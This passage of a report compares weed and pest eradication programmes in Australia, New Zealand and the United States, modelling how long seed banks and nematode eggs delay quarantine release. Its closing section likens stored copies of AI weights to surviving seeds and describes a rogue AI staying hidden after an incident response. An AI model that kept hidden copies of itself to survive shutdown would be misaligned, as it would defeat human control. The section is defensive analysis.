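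In the simplified formula, with *e* at 0.4, the lowest possible expected cost is about ten surveys. If managers will accept a cost of 15, they could stop after eight surveys and stay within that limit as long as the true chance of presence was no more than about four times their estimate. If they stopped after 14, the true chance could be up to about 70 times their estimate.

A single detection rate for a whole programme can also obscure which sites carry the most risk. Suppose that half the sites are open ground where *e* is 0.4 and half are scrub where it is 0.1. Managers who use the average of 0.25 would stop everywhere after 11 years. The weed would then have a 0.015 per cent chance of surviving unnoticed at each open site but a 1.3 per cent chance at each scrub site, so almost all the remaining risk would be in the scrub. Separate estimates would let managers stop earlier on open ground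 and spend the savings where plants are harder to see. But Hauser and colleagues warn that detection rates measured in one environment are difficult to apply to another, so managers may need trials in each main type of vegetation.

Even good estimates may not protect a programme from pressure to stop early. McCarthy says in *Killing off alien invaders* that many eradication programmes fail, often because they end too soon, and that it is hard to justify spending on a species nobody can find. A cost calculation could make this worse, because an official who wants to close a programme can choose a low figure for the damage. Rout answers that an explicit calculation at least lets other people see and challenge such choices. Agreeing on the figures before surveys stop finding the plant also helps, because nobody yet knows which answer would be convenient.

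The calculation can also give managers a strong argument for continuing. At the site where *e* is 0.1 and a wrong declaration costs as much as 1,000 surveys, a fifth survey after four clear years would, by the simple formula, prevent expected damage worth about 67 times its cost.

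## How long whole programmes take and why some are abandoned

A programme ends only when its last site has completed the monitoring period. At many sites, plants reappear and the monitoring period starts again. Panetta and colleagues modelled this process for the Australian programmes against branched broomrape and Siam weed to estimate how long each would take if it continued as it had between 1999 and 2008.

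### A model of active and monitored land

The model tracks the area of infested land. Each year a fraction *c* of the active land becomes monitored, and some of the monitored land reverts. For land that has been clear for *i* years, the yearly reversion rate is

*R*(*i*) = *a* + *b* · ln(*i*)

Since ln(1) is zero, *a* is the reversion rate in the first clear year. *b* is negative and determines how quickly the rate falls after that. Land that stays clear for the whole monitoring period is no longer counted, and the programme ends when no active or monitored land remains.

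The table gives the values that Panetta and colleagues fitted to the survey records and the reversion rates those values imply for the third clear year.

| | Branched broomrape | Siam weed |
|---|---|---|
| Active land that becomes clear each year (*c*) | 69.6% | 11.8% |
| Reversion rate in the first clear year (*a*) | 0.204 | 0.323 |
| Change in the reversion rate (*b*) | −0.098 | −0.174 |
| Reversion rate in the third clear year | 0.096 | 0.132 |
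| Clear years required | 12 | 7 |

If each programme starts with 1,000 active sites of equal size, 696 of the broomrape sites become clear in the first year. Plants reappear at 142 of them, leaving 554 to reach a second clear year, 479 a third and 433 a fourth. About 368 complete all 12 years without a reversion, and the rest have to start the 12 years again. Only 118 of the Siam weed sites become clear in the first year. Of these, 80 reach a second clear year and about 48 complete all seven years.

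With the best conceivable performance, the programmes could have eradicated broomrape in 22 years and Siam weed in 23, counting from 2008. At their actual performance, they would take an average of 62 years for broomrape and 248 for Siam weed, finishing in about 2070 and 2256. Panetta and colleagues concluded that nobody could expect to eradicate Siam weed unless the programme improved greatly.

The fitted values imply that active broomrape land would shrink by about 17 per cent a year. At that rate, the 1,634 hectares active in 2008 would take about 50 years to fall to roughly a tenth of a hectare, and the last patch would then need 12 clear years. Active Siam weed land would shrink by only about 4 per cent a year, from 13,276 hectares.

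### What held each programme back

The next table shows roughly how long the same equations give if one problem disappears and everything else stays the same.

| | Branched broomrape | Siam weed |
|---|---|---|
| Actual performance | 62 years | 248 years |
| No site ever reverts | 20 years | 90 years |
| Every active site becomes clear within a year | 55 years | 60 years |

(The 20 years is less than the published minimum of 22 because that minimum still allows about a fifth of broomrape land to revert in its first clear year.)

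Reversions were the main problem in eradicating broomrape, because paddocks that were clear under cereals often had broomrape again under pasture. Preventing every reversion would have shortened the programme by about two-thirds, while clearing active sites faster would have saved only about seven years.

Most Siam weed sites never became clear. Crews did not visit all of them consistently, and at some they could not kill the plants before they seeded. To have any chance of finishing within 60 years, the programme needed 20 per cent of its active sites to become clear each year, but the highest rate on record was 14 per cent. The government had recently doubled the budget to AUD 1.3 million a year, which Panetta and colleagues expected to help.

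These forecasts are rough. The fitted curves explain only 45 per cent of the variation in reversion rates for broomrape and 27 per cent for Siam weed. The paper gives the mean yearly clearance rate for Siam weed as 11.8 per cent, but the nine rates it lists average about 8.5 per cent, which would lengthen the forecast to more than 300 years. The model also biases the forecasts upwards by counting a site as active again whenever a plant appears, even if a crew kills the plant before it seeds, and downwards by assuming that surveyors have already found every infestation.

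Panetta and colleagues also tested the effect of a wrong estimate of maximum seed persistence. For a broomrape programme that aims to finish in 25 years, raising the estimate from 12 years to 14 meant reversions had to fall faster. With a 50-year target, it made almost no difference. Most of a long programme is spent clearing sites and keeping them clear, and the extra two years are added only once, after the last site has become clear.

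The test changed the length of the monitoring period but not the reversion rates. In a real paddock, longer-lived seeds would also produce more reversions, which were what held the broomrape programme back. The test therefore doesn't show that long-lived seeds do little harm.

### The end of the broomrape programme

The broomrape programme did not last long enough to test the forecast. PIRSA puts its cost at about AUD 42 million between 2003 and 2011. Independent reviews in 2003, 2004, 2005 and 2008 had all found eradication feasible. According to the National Steering Committee for Branched Broomrape's *Transition to Management Plan for Branched Broomrape* (2012), a fifth review in May 2011, by Panetta and two others, found that eradication was not feasible with the money the programme had or could expect to get. The national body that oversaw the programme accepted the findings that August.

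By then surveyors had been finding new infestations for almost two decades. PIRSA records 16 known sites in 1998–99, 116 by the end of spring 1999 and 236 a year later. By 2010 there were 824 infested paddocks, and the final survey in 2011 found 28 more. Grazing and herbicides had hidden the weed in many places, so some of these infestations were probably old ones that earlier surveys had missed.

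Each newly found paddock started its own quarantine period. The 28 found in 2011 could not have left quarantine until 2023, even if no broomrape ever came up in them again. A programme that keeps finding new sites cannot set an end date, and Panetta and colleagues did not account for such finds in their figure of 62 years.

The seeds were also lasting longer than planned. After early results from the burial trials, programme staff estimated that the seed bank would take 15 to 20 years to empty instead of 12, which would extend the work to 2035. That date was optimistic, because it allowed for slower seed decay but not for decades of reversions.

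Meanwhile, the reasons for eradicating branched broomrape had weakened. In March 2011 a genetic analysis in Europe identified it as *Phelipanche mutelii*, which does less damage to crops than the species officials thought they were fighting. It mainly attacks plants in the daisy family, and surveyors in South Australia had mostly found it on a daisy called Cretan weed. The National Steering Committee for Branched Broomrape noted that nobody had observed production losses in the quarantine area. Officials had also feared that other countries would refuse Australian grain and hay, but only buyers of small seeds had asked for proof that shipments were free of broomrape.

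Consultants using 2001 production figures had put the present value of future losses from broomrape at AUD 243 million. The programme cost about AUD 4.2 million a year, which over 62 years has a present value of about AUD 80 million at a 5 per cent discount rate. If the original estimate of losses was right, even a 62-year programme could have been worthwhile, provided it had at least a one-in-three chance of preventing them. If broomrape did little damage, the programme was hard to justify at any realistic chance of success.

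The programme would have taken so long because the seeds were long-lived and new finds kept coming, and it was not worth continuing because the plant did no damage. The reclassification was probably not the only reason for stopping. The review's stated objection was feasibility, and the absence of crop losses was evident before the genetic result arrived.

Nobody outside government had much reason to keep the programme going either. Australian governments and farm industries share the cost of eradicating plant pests under an agreement that did not cover weeds, and no single industry had the most to lose from broomrape. The reviewers found no public benefits large enough to justify more government money without an industry partner.

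Quarantine ended in 2014. Eight years later, PIRSA knew of no resulting trade problems and no broomrape in other regions of the state. This suggests that giving up did little harm, at least in the first decade.

### What became of Siam weed

The Siam weed programme ended a year later for different reasons. The weed's seeds die fairly quickly, with none alive after seven years in the burial trial, and there was little doubt about the damage the plant could do. A 2008 analysis cited by Panetta and colleagues estimated the programme's benefits at AUD 4.5 billion, including AUD 2.9 billion for agriculture.

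Surveyors first found Siam weed near Tully in 1994. It appeared to be confined to two small catchments, and governments funded a five-year eradication programme within weeks. But the weed had probably been in Australia for at least 25 years by then, and by 2008 crews knew of 418 infestations.

Australia's official notice to other countries, IPPC's *Siam weed in Queensland, Australia transitions to management* (2013), reports that eradication stopped because officials decided in 2012 that they could not confidently find the limits of the infestation across the catchments of north Queensland. The known infestations covered only 159 hectares, but they were scattered along more than 400 km between Mossman and Townsville.

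The work involved was also greater than those 159 hectares suggest. Panetta and colleagues' figures include a 200-metre buffer around the outermost plants of each infestation, so one isolated plant accounts for nearly 13 hectares. On that basis, the infested area in 2008 was 14,778 hectares. Crews had to search much of it repeatedly, although Siam weed grew on hardly any of it.

The end of national funding left the work to landholders and local councils. In FNQROC's newsletter *Natural Asset Management* (2012), north Queensland's councils complained that a managed "transition" simply passed the job down to them. Stopping did visible harm here, unlike in the broomrape district. Five years later, *Siam weed (Chromolaena odorata) the recent past and options for the future!* (Green 2017) reported that the weed was spreading around its known sites and had turned up in several catchments that people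 had thought were free of it.

Officials in the Northern Territory later gave up on eradication too, after a survey found infestations far from roads and animal tracks. They concluded that wind had carried the seeds there.

Efforts against Siam weed now include releasing a fly whose larvae form galls in the plant's stems. *Climatic influences on post-release populations of the biological control agent Cecidochares connexa* (Pukallus, Kronk and Butler, 2023) reports releases in eight Queensland council areas since late 2019. Northern Territory staff released the fly on Croker Island in December 2025, according to the NT Government's *Gall flies released on Croker Island*. The fly may weaken the plants and slow their spread, but it is a tool for managing Siam weed rather than eradicating it.

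### Queensland's remaining tropical weeds

Queensland also leads a national programme against five other tropical weeds: limnocharis, mikania vine and three species of miconia. It began in the early 2000s, and crews are still working on all five. The response has cost AUD 35.8 million since 2002, according to the Australian Government's *National tropical weeds* page. In November 2024, the governments funding it approved another four-year plan (Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry, 2024). The plan runs to 2028 and has a budget of AUD 25 million.

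Officials dropped a sixth target, *Miconia crenata*, from the programme in 2015 after the discovery of a new infested area convinced them that eradication was no longer feasible. As with Siam weed, the decision was due to the extent of the infestation rather than a new finding about the plant's seeds.

Limnocharis shows most clearly how a persistent seed bank alone can prolong a programme. Crews visit its sites every month, and in the three years to June 2024 they found no mature plants in known infested areas. Even so, Brooks and Erbacher (2025), in *Progress of the National Tropical Weeds Eradication Program*, report that sites along creeks and drains need more than ten years of control followed by 20 years of monitoring. Seeds that fell before anyone discovered the plants are enough to make this work necessary. People also grow limnocharis as a vegetable and sell it online, so new sites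 keep appearing.

*Miconia calvescens*, the largest problem, took up 72 per cent of the 5,311 worker-days crews spent in the field in 2023–24. Each year crews find mature plants in fewer than 0.3 per cent of its more than 1,200 known areas, so most seedlings must come from old seeds. Yet 32 per cent of those areas were still in the control phase in June 2024. Reversions to that phase and new patches near known ones had cancelled out most of the progress elsewhere.

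In 2023–24, crews found mature *Miconia nervosa* plants in 7 per cent of the species' known areas. The shrub can reproduce at about a year old, so some of those plants may have added new seed to the soil.

Mikania vine is the closest to eradication. Only 14 per cent of its areas were in the control phase, and 58 per cent had been clear for six years or more. Some mikania seeds have survived for 12 years in burial trials, but plants in the field seldom reappear after five clear years. The surviving seeds may be too few, or too deep, to produce many seedlings. Brooks and Erbacher say the programme is using the mikania records to work out when it can declare an infestation eradicated. The criteria will include the number of clear years, the time since the last mature plant and how thoroughly crews have searched.

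### Kochia in Western Australia

Kochia (*Bassia scoparia*) shows how quickly a programme can progress when old seeds don't delay it. Farmers in Western Australia planted this shrubby annual around 1990 to restore salty land. By late 1991 they had sown it at 68 sites, up to 850 km apart, and it was soon spreading by itself at 52 of them. In 1993 it covered 3,277 hectares, a larger area than most eradicated weeds have covered.

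Officials began removing kochia within about two years of its introduction. Dodd reports in *Comparison of the eradication programs for kochia* that by February 1996, only one in eight of the farms infested in January 1993 still had the weed. According to Weeds Australia, plants stopped appearing in treated areas two years after treatment began, and the last sighting in the state was in March 2000.

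Crews controlled seed production well in both the limnocharis and kochia programmes, but limnocharis sites needed more than ten years of control and kochia sites needed about two. Kochia's seeds have limited dormancy, so most of them germinate or die soon after they fall.

But the kochia programme also had almost every other advantage. Officials knew from sales records where farmers had planted kochia, and fences around most of those sites kept it from spreading. The plants were easy to see and grew for a long time before they seeded. The programme was also well funded from the start. Without the sales records, crews might have spent years searching this large region for scattered infestations, and the short life of the seeds would have helped much less.

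### Mixed results in New Zealand

In *Progress toward Environmental Weed Eradication in New Zealand*, the ecologist Clayson Howell followed 111 programmes that the Department of Conservation started between 1998 and 2004. They targeted 43 species at 1,412 infestations. By 2007–08 the department had abandoned 21 programmes, and only four had cleared every known infestation. Nearly half of the 90 still running had not cleared any.

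Howell tested ten factors that might explain a programme's progress, including seed longevity, the area infested and the hours worked. None of these three had a detectable effect. The best predictor was which of the department's local offices ran the programme. In the most successful group of offices, programmes had cleared an average of 66 per cent of their infestations, compared with 0.7 per cent in the least successful group. The statistical method searches for the groupings that differ most, so it probably exaggerates the gap.

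The result for seed longevity is weaker evidence than it looks. The study put all species whose seeds live for more than five years in one class. It also measured how many infestations had no visible plants, but seeds can remain in the soil long after the plants are gone. Most of the programmes were still struggling to remove visible plants, so old seeds were not yet their main obstacle.

Comparing programmes that target the same species is more informative, because the type of seed is roughly constant. Thirteen programmes targeted oriental bittersweet, a climbing vine. One cleared all its infestations, but the average programme cleared only 17 per cent. Seed longevity can't explain that difference, so the causes must lie in the sites or in how people managed them.

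Incomplete surveys caused most of the failures. In 15 of the 21 abandoned programmes, staff had not found the full extent of the weed when they began. In Whangarei, staff controlling butterflybush found 131 new infestations in four years. Missed visits slowed many of the surviving programmes, and in 35 of the 90, staff visited fewer than three-quarters of the infestations in an average year. Some staff told Howell that they saw no value in spending all day looking for a weed they did not find.

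In 1972 the government set out to remove 29 introduced plants from Raoul Island, a remote New Zealand nature reserve of 2,943 hectares. Seven that occupied small areas, including pampas grass, appear to be gone, although crews still check for seedlings. The seven main targets were already widespread, and progress against them has been slow, with setbacks whenever crews discover new patches. The same programme dealt with both groups, so the difference in results is probably due to the area infested rather than to funding or management, though the species may also differ in how long their seeds live.

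### How much seed persistence explains

Galera, Rudak and Wódkiewicz (2022), in *Unified system describing factors related to the eradication of an alien plant*, list 24 factors that affect whether an eradication succeeds, including how long seeds and other propagules survive. They advise considering the factors together because the factors affect one another. A handful of programmes is too few to measure each factor separately, but the Australian cases differ enough to rule out some explanations.

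| Weed | Seed persistence | Extent | Start of programme | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kochia | Limited dormancy | 3,277 ha at mostly known sites | About two years after introduction | Last seen in 2000 |
| Siam weed | About seven years | 159 ha scattered over 400 km | Probably decades after arrival | Abandoned in 2012 |
| Branched broomrape | Decades | 852 paddocks, with more found each year | National surveys seven years after discovery | Abandoned in 2011 |
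| Mikania vine | At least 12 years for some seeds | A few small infestations | Soon after discovery | Most areas clear, work continues |
| Limnocharis | Up to 20 years | About 50 small sites | Soon after discovery | Almost no mature plants, work continues |

Neither seed persistence nor total area is enough to explain which programmes governments abandoned. They gave up on Siam weed but not on mikania or limnocharis, whose seeds persist for longer. Kochia was eradicated even though it covered about 20 times as much ground as Siam weed. Unlike with Siam weed, officials knew where nearly all of the kochia was.

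Late discovery gives a weed more time to spread to places where nobody thinks to look and to build up a seed bank at each site. The larger seed bank adds only a few years to the programme if it decays steadily. An undiscovered site is worse, because plants there keep adding seed until someone finds it.

A programme takes at least as long as seeds survive in the soil, and how much longer it takes depends largely on the number of unknown or neglected sites. The red witchweed programme at Mackay fits this pattern. The seeds are long-lived, but only a small group of farms is infested, and the programme is close to finishing.

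The effect of funding is harder to separate from other causes. Howell found no link between hours spent and progress, and PIRSA describes the broomrape programme as adequately funded. A shortage of money may have done more harm to the Siam weed programme, since its budget doubled only after more than a decade of missed visits. By then the weed had spread across several catchments.

Persistent seeds also make funding less secure, because a longer programme needs more renewals. According to PIRSA, governments were reluctant to share the cost each time the broomrape funding came up for renewal. Suppose a programme needs a new grant every three years and has a 95 per cent chance of getting it each time. A 22-year programme would need seven renewals and have a 70 per cent chance of getting them all. A 62-year programme would need 20 and have a 36 per cent chance, even if crews never missed a plant.

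## Pests that survive as dormant eggs and cysts

Potato cyst nematodes are a well-documented example of an animal pest that survives control work as dormant eggs. These microscopic roundworms feed on the roots of potatoes, tomatoes and eggplants. Unchecked populations can cut yields by 20 to 70 per cent, according to APHIS's programme page *Pale Cyst Nematode*. Of the two species, the pale cyst nematode (*Globodera pallida*) is the target of an eradication programme in Idaho, and the golden nematode (*Globodera rostochiensis*) infests parts of New York and once infested farms near Perth, Western Australia.

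### How a dead nematode protects its eggs

When a mated female potato cyst nematode dies, her body hardens into a half-millimetre cyst that stays in the soil after the harvest. PCN Hub (2022), a British information service, says each cyst contains up to 600 eggs, each holding a dormant juvenile. APHIS gives a range of 300 to 500 eggs.

Chemicals from potato roots trigger the eggs to hatch. Researchers have been trying to identify these chemicals since 1922, and the most active one they have isolated from potato is solanoeclepin A, according to *UPLC-MS/MS analysis and biological activity of the potato cyst nematode hatching stimulant*. A juvenile that hatches near a root enters it and makes the plant form a feeding site. A juvenile that hatches with no host root nearby soon starves, as witchweed and broomrape seedlings do.

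Some eggs do not respond to the hatching signal. *Gene expression changes in diapause or quiescent potato cyst nematode, Globodera pallida* distinguishes quiescent eggs, which resume development when conditions improve, from eggs in diapause, which stay inactive for a set period even in good conditions. One potato crop can therefore leave live eggs in the soil. Only diapause is dormancy as seed biologists define it.

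However, many eggs hatch without a host. Whitehead (1995), in *Decline of potato cyst nematodes, Globodera rostochiensis and Globodera pallida*, followed nine populations for four years in small plots of barley, which is not a host. Egg numbers fell by 12.8 to 40.5 per cent a year, and the average decline did not differ significantly between the two species. In two Irish fields without potatoes, golden nematode populations fell by 57 per cent in the first year and 40 per cent in the second. *The influence of in-egg mortality and spontaneous hatching* attributes 76 to 80 per cent of that decline to spontaneous hatching.

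Estimates of how long the last eggs survive vary. APHIS uses 30 years and cites a 1996 survey of Northern Irish fields by the nematologist Susan Turner. EPPO's summary of the same survey describes the cysts as "possibly up to 25 years old", so 30 years is not a precise measurement. A Norwegian study found survival for 12 years. Differences in yearly decline could account for much of this range. A cyst with 500 eggs would be expected to have one left after 12 years at Whitehead's fastest rate of decline, and after 45 years at the slowest.

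### The Idaho programme

In 2006 the nematologist Saad Hafez found pale cyst nematode in loose soil from a truck taking potatoes to a packing shed in eastern Idaho. Canada, Mexico and Korea stopped importing Idaho potatoes, and Japan stopped importing all U.S. potatoes. Japan did not accept Idaho potatoes again until 2017.

The infestation was fairly compact. Surveyors had found 27 infested fields by April 2018 and 29 by that November, when APHIS (2019) put the infested area at 3,277 acres. By 2025 they had found 32, all within a radius of 8.5 miles (about 14 km). The programme has taken more than 540,000 soil samples elsewhere in the state without finding the nematode.

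The limits of this infestation are easier to find than those of a weed with windblown seeds. Nematodes generally move no more than one or two metres a year through the soil on their own, so nearly all long-distance spread comes from people moving soil. When APHIS confirms an infested field, it searches ten years of records for other fields that may have received soil from it. These "associated" fields also go under quarantine, and crews wash or steam any machinery that leaves an infested or associated field.

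Crews fumigate infested fields with 1,3-dichloropropene (Telone II), most recently in October 2024 on about 538 acres. A landowner can also plant litchi tomato (*Solanum sisymbriifolium*), a spiny South American herb that makes the eggs hatch but prevents the juveniles from reproducing. The Idaho Potato Commission calls this "suicide hatch". It works like the false hosts that crews plant against witchweed.

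Reports differ on how well litchi tomato works. *Crop Rotation with Resistant Potato and Solanum sisymbriifolium to Control Globodera pallida* found that one season of it reduced the number of eggs left in each cyst by about 70 per cent. The resistant potato Innovator achieved the same reduction, but fewer of the eggs left after litchi tomato were viable. Kovalev (2026), in *No Silver Bullet for Idaho's Pale Cyst Nematode*, reports reductions of more than 80 per cent, and up to 99 per cent for trap crops. The table applies the simple decay model to these figures, starting from a million eggs.

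| Conditions | Eggs left after a year | Years until a 99% chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| Barley, slowest decline | 87% | 134 |
| Barley, fastest decline | 60% | 35 |
| Litchi tomato or resistant potato, rotation study | 30% | 15 |
| Litchi tomato, typical result in Kovalev | 20% | 11 |
| Trap crop, best result in Kovalev | 1% | 4 |

A million eggs is about 2,500 full cysts, so a badly infested field would take longer. The model also assumes that a trap crop works as well in its fourth year as in its first, which is doubtful if the remaining eggs are those least ready to hatch. The trade magazine Spudman (2026) reports that three-year rotations of trap crops achieved "near-eradication" in Idaho field studies. That would be an excellent result for a farmer, but a quarantine programme would still have to deal with the remaining eggs.

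### Three tests for live eggs

An infested field has to pass three tests before APHIS releases it. The first uses Meldola's blue, a stain that dead eggs absorb and live ones do not. Dead eggs can look intact under a microscope, according to AHDB (2019), a British farming body. Technicians who only counted eggs would therefore overestimate the number still alive. The stain also identifies live eggs in diapause, which a hatching test could miss.

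If the stain shows no live eggs, researchers at the University of Idaho put cysts from the field into pots with potato plants that the nematode can infect. After 16 weeks, they check whether any nematodes have reproduced. They run this test three times over about 18 months, which gives eggs in diapause more than one chance to hatch.

For the last test, the farmer grows three crops of susceptible potatoes in the field, and surveyors sample the whole field after each harvest. If they find a live egg, the ban on potatoes returns. A field that passes all three rounds leaves quarantine.

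The first did so on 2 July 2025, 13 years after surveyors confirmed the infestation there, according to APHIS (2025). It covered about 120 acres. The latest quarterly report on the agency's programme page, APHIS's *Pale Cyst Nematode (PCN) Eradication Program* (2025), gives the programme's status as of 30 September 2025.

| Stage reached | Fields | Acres |
|---|---|---|
| Live eggs still present | 2 | 279 |
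| No live eggs by staining, greenhouse tests under way | 8 | 814 |
| Passed the greenhouse tests, may grow potatoes for the field test | 21 | 2,327 |
| Released | 1 | 120 |

The 31 fields still quarantined as infested covered 3,420 acres (about 1,380 hectares). The programme was still running in October 2026, when Kovalev described researchers' case for combining trap crops, fumigation and resistant varieties.

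Progress looked much faster in the laboratory than in the field. Seven fields had passed the greenhouse tests by October 2014 (Spudman, *Idaho PCN eradication progresses*, 2014). By April 2018, technicians could no longer detect live eggs in 22 of the 27 known infested fields (Spudman, 2018). Yet no field was released for another seven years. Some of that delay is due to farmers, who decide when to plant potatoes again.

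The rest is due to failures in the field test. By September 2025, 13 fields had a result from at least one round. One had been released, four had passed two rounds and one had passed a single round, but surveyors had found live eggs in the other seven. If APHIS had relied on the laboratory tests alone, it could have released all seven with live nematodes in the soil. Because of the rules on cleaning machinery, new cysts brought in after the laboratory tests are unlikely to explain so many failures.

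### How small infestations escape detection

In 2018, after a lawsuit by Mickelsen Farms and others, a federal court ordered APHIS to let the public comment on its release tests. The agency then had to explain the science behind its sampling. APHIS's *Amendments to the Pale Cyst Nematode Regulations* (2020) calculates that a survey taking about 22 kg of soil per hectare has a 99 per cent chance of detecting a patch with 50 cysts per kilogram at its centre. The chance falls to 22 per cent for a patch with five cysts per kilogram at its centre, although the soil there would contain 2,000 eggs per kilogram if each cyst held 400.

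Three surveys of an unchanged patch would have only a 53 per cent chance of finding it, so the farmer has to grow potatoes between surveys. If each crop multiplied the cysts tenfold, a patch with five per kilogram would have 50 after one harvest, and the next survey would almost certainly find it.

A much sparser patch could still go undetected. If it starts with one cyst in 200 kg of soil and increases at the same rate, it reaches five per kilogram only after the third crop, so the three surveys together have roughly a one-in-four chance of detecting it. The real chance should be somewhat better because surveyors take about 56 kg of soil per hectare in the field test, but that is still only about one part in 70,000 of the nearly 4,000 tonnes in the top 30 cm.

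In the final rule, APHIS puts the chance of detecting "small populations" in an associated field at more than 95 per cent after one host crop and close to 99 per cent after two. Those figures fit a patch with 50 cysts per kilogram, but not one with five. They give the chance of detecting nematodes that are present, so they do not mean that a field with two clear surveys has only a 1 per cent chance of being infested.

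Some commenters on the rule thought the programme was too strict. One wanted it to adopt a European sampling rate of 1.28 pounds per acre, less than a tenth of what APHIS takes from associated fields. The agency replied that European countries are managing a widespread pest, so they can tolerate missing small infestations. It added that nematode numbers there are still rising and that land fit for seed potatoes shrinks every year.

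Two state agriculture departments argued the opposite, that three potato crops were too few, and cited the Norwegian and Northern Irish evidence of long survival. APHIS answered that they seemed to be thinking of an older version of the test, and that fumigation shortens the eggs' lives. At the time, no infested field had completed the process. The seven later failures partly support both sides, because nematodes had survived the treatments but the field test found them before the fields were released.

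### The golden nematode in New York and Western Australia

Officials in New York have been fighting the golden nematode since 1941, according to the University of Idaho's *U of I Key in PCN Win* (2025). Idaho borrowed many of its methods from them, including grid sampling and steam cleaning. Idaho regulates individual fields, while New York regulates large blocks of land or entire counties.

New York growers also have suitable resistant varieties, which Idaho growers lack. Breeders have released several white and red potatoes that resist the two races of golden nematode found in New York, but no potato of the Russet Burbank type combines resistance to the pale species with the qualities growers want, according to Science Societies' *Managing Plant-Parasitic Nematodes in Pacific Northwest Potatoes*. Resistant varieties let farmers earn money from infested land while keeping nematode numbers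 down. They also make it less urgent to remove the last cysts, which may be one reason golden nematode is still in New York after more than 80 years.

Western Australia had a far smaller outbreak, with about 15 hectares infested. Surveyors found golden nematode on six properties near Perth between 1986 and 1989. Officials quarantined the properties and fumigated every infested site intensively. The official notice, IPPC's *Eradication of Potato Cyst Nematode (PCN) from Western Australia* (2010), records no detection after 1989 and a declaration of eradication on 13 September 2010.

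The state therefore waited 21 years, less than the 30 that APHIS assumes the eggs can live. At Whitehead's slowest rate, nearly 6 per cent of any eggs that survived the fumigation would still have been alive in 2010, and at the fastest, about one in 50,000. Waiting alone could not show which rate was closer to the truth.

Officials had test results, which were stronger evidence than the passage of time. They took soil samples on a 3-metre grid across the infested properties and tested potato crops throughout the Perth area, carrying out more than 31,000 tests. In a final phase from 2006 to 2010, technicians examined material from 2.9 tonnes of soil and grew potatoes over two seasons in 180 kg of soil from the original properties. *Area freedom from potato cyst nematode*, from Western Australia's agriculture department, reports that these tests found no viable cysts.

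The pot tests were particularly valuable because the state had made resistant potatoes compulsory in the quarantine area. Resistant plants help empty the cysts but produce few new ones, so a small surviving population would have been hard to find in the fields. The notice gives the chance of detection in the final phase as 96 to 100 per cent. It does not give the infestation density used to calculate that figure, and the Idaho calculations show how much density matters.

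### A moth whose eggs last one winter

The spongy moth (*Lymantria dispar*), formerly known as the gypsy moth, has a much shorter dormant stage. Females lay their eggs on tree trunks and other surfaces in summer, and the caterpillars hatch the following spring and strip trees of their leaves. Eggs that fail to hatch that spring die. The moth has one generation a year, so any population that survives a treatment has to produce adults by the next summer.

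Surveyors can catch adult male moths in traps baited with a synthetic copy of the female's scent, which attracts them from a distance. If a summer's traps have a 90 per cent chance of catching at least one moth from a surviving population, that population has only a 1 per cent chance of escaping two summers in a row. Surveyors trap for a second summer because the first might miss a surviving population, not because they need to wait for old eggs to die.

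*To sample or eradicate?* (2008) models the cheapest number of traps for finding isolated infestations in the United States. Infestations that grow at a moderate rate need the most traps. Slow-growing ones need few because they are still small and cheap to treat when someone finds them, and very fast-growing ones need few because they soon become easy to detect. The two states whose records the researchers examined used far more traps than the model's optimum, perhaps because officials wanted to avoid any risk of missing an infestation.

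### What determines the length of the wait

The moth, the nematodes and branched broomrape differ in how long the dormant stage can last, whether it ends without a host, and how easy it is to test for.

| Pest | Longest survival | Hatching or germination without a host | Testing for the dormant stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spongy moth | One winter | All surviving eggs hatch in spring | Unnecessary, as traps catch adults the next summer |
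| Potato cyst nematodes | Estimates from 12 to 30 years | Common | Practical, but misses sparse patches |
| Branched broomrape | Decades | None in PIRSA's trial | Practical only where someone has mapped a plant |

Hatching without a host can shorten a programme enormously. *Combining Masculinizing Resistance, Rotation, and Biocontrol to Achieve Durable Suppression*, a model of the pale cyst nematode, in effect calculates the share of eggs that survive a year without a host or biological control as

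*s* = (1 − *μ*)(1 − *h*)

where *μ* is the fraction that die inside the cyst and *h* is the fraction of the rest that hatch by accident. For example, if 10 per cent die and 40 per cent of the others hatch, 54 per cent remain. A million eggs would then take 30 years to reach a 99 per cent chance that none is left. If no eggs hatched without a host, 90 per cent would remain each year and the wait would be 175 years. A trap crop that raised *h* to 80 per cent would cut it to 11.

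A nematode juvenile that hatches without a host dies unseen in the soil, so hatching does not reveal nematodes the way germination reveals weeds. As with broomrape in a paddock without hosts, years without detections are weak evidence of eradication unless someone also samples the soil or grows a host in it.

Idaho's rules allow land to leave quarantine after either a long wait or repeated testing. Land that has grown no host crop for 30 years needs only a single soil survey. At Whitehead's slowest rate of decline, about 1.6 per cent of the eggs would still be alive by then, probably too few for one survey to find. The laboratory tests take at least three years and three potato crops take at least another three, so a field can qualify as little as six years after the stain first shows no live eggs. Testing can therefore be faster and more convincing, but it requires growing the host on infested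 land without letting the pest escape. Cleaning the machinery makes this feasible for a nematode that moves a metre or two a year, but it would not contain a weed whose seeds blow away on the wind.

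## Whether stored copies of AI weights pose the same timing problem

To stop a rogue AI, one outside the control of the people responsible for it, responders have to find every computer running it and shut it down. But if a copy of its weights, the file needed to run it, survives on another drive, someone can start the same AI again a week or twenty years later. Like a crew that has pulled up every visible plant, the responders have to decide how long to keep looking before they declare the AI gone.

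*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on how to respond when people lose control of an AI system, warns that a rogue AI that survived the response would probably stay hidden, and that people would be tempted to restore the infrastructure they had disabled. Restoring it too soon would be much like releasing a paddock from quarantine too early, although the paper deals with an AI that is still running. The comparison with seeds is this report's own, not a finding from AI research, and the calculations below use made-up values to illustrate the reasoning.

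### A file need not age

AI weights on a forgotten drive are a little like seeds in a seed bank, because each year there is some chance that they become unusable. Drives eventually fail, and old software may not work on new machines.

A keeper can preserve AI weights indefinitely by copying them to a new drive every few years, because each copy is identical to the original, however old the original is. By contrast, about half the broomrape seeds in PIRSA's laboratory bottles were dead after nine or ten years, and nobody could have reversed their ageing.

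A weed can renew its seed bank only by growing and setting seed, which gives a crew a chance to see it. Model weights can be copied without running the model, so renewing a stored copy need not expose it in the same way. A copy that somebody maintains has a yearly survival rate of practically 100 per cent, while the rate is lower for a copy on a drive left in a cupboard.

Encryption gives responders one advantage that weed crews lack. An encrypted file is useless without its key, so destroying the key disables every copy that depends on it, including copies that nobody has found. This works only if the developer encrypted the weights before losing control of the copy and nobody took the key as well.

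### Nothing happens until someone runs it

By seed biologists' definition, a stored file is not dormant, because nothing in the file prevents it from running. It lacks only hardware, electricity and a command to start, much as a seed in a paper bag lacks only water. A person, a scheduled program or another AI system can give that command.

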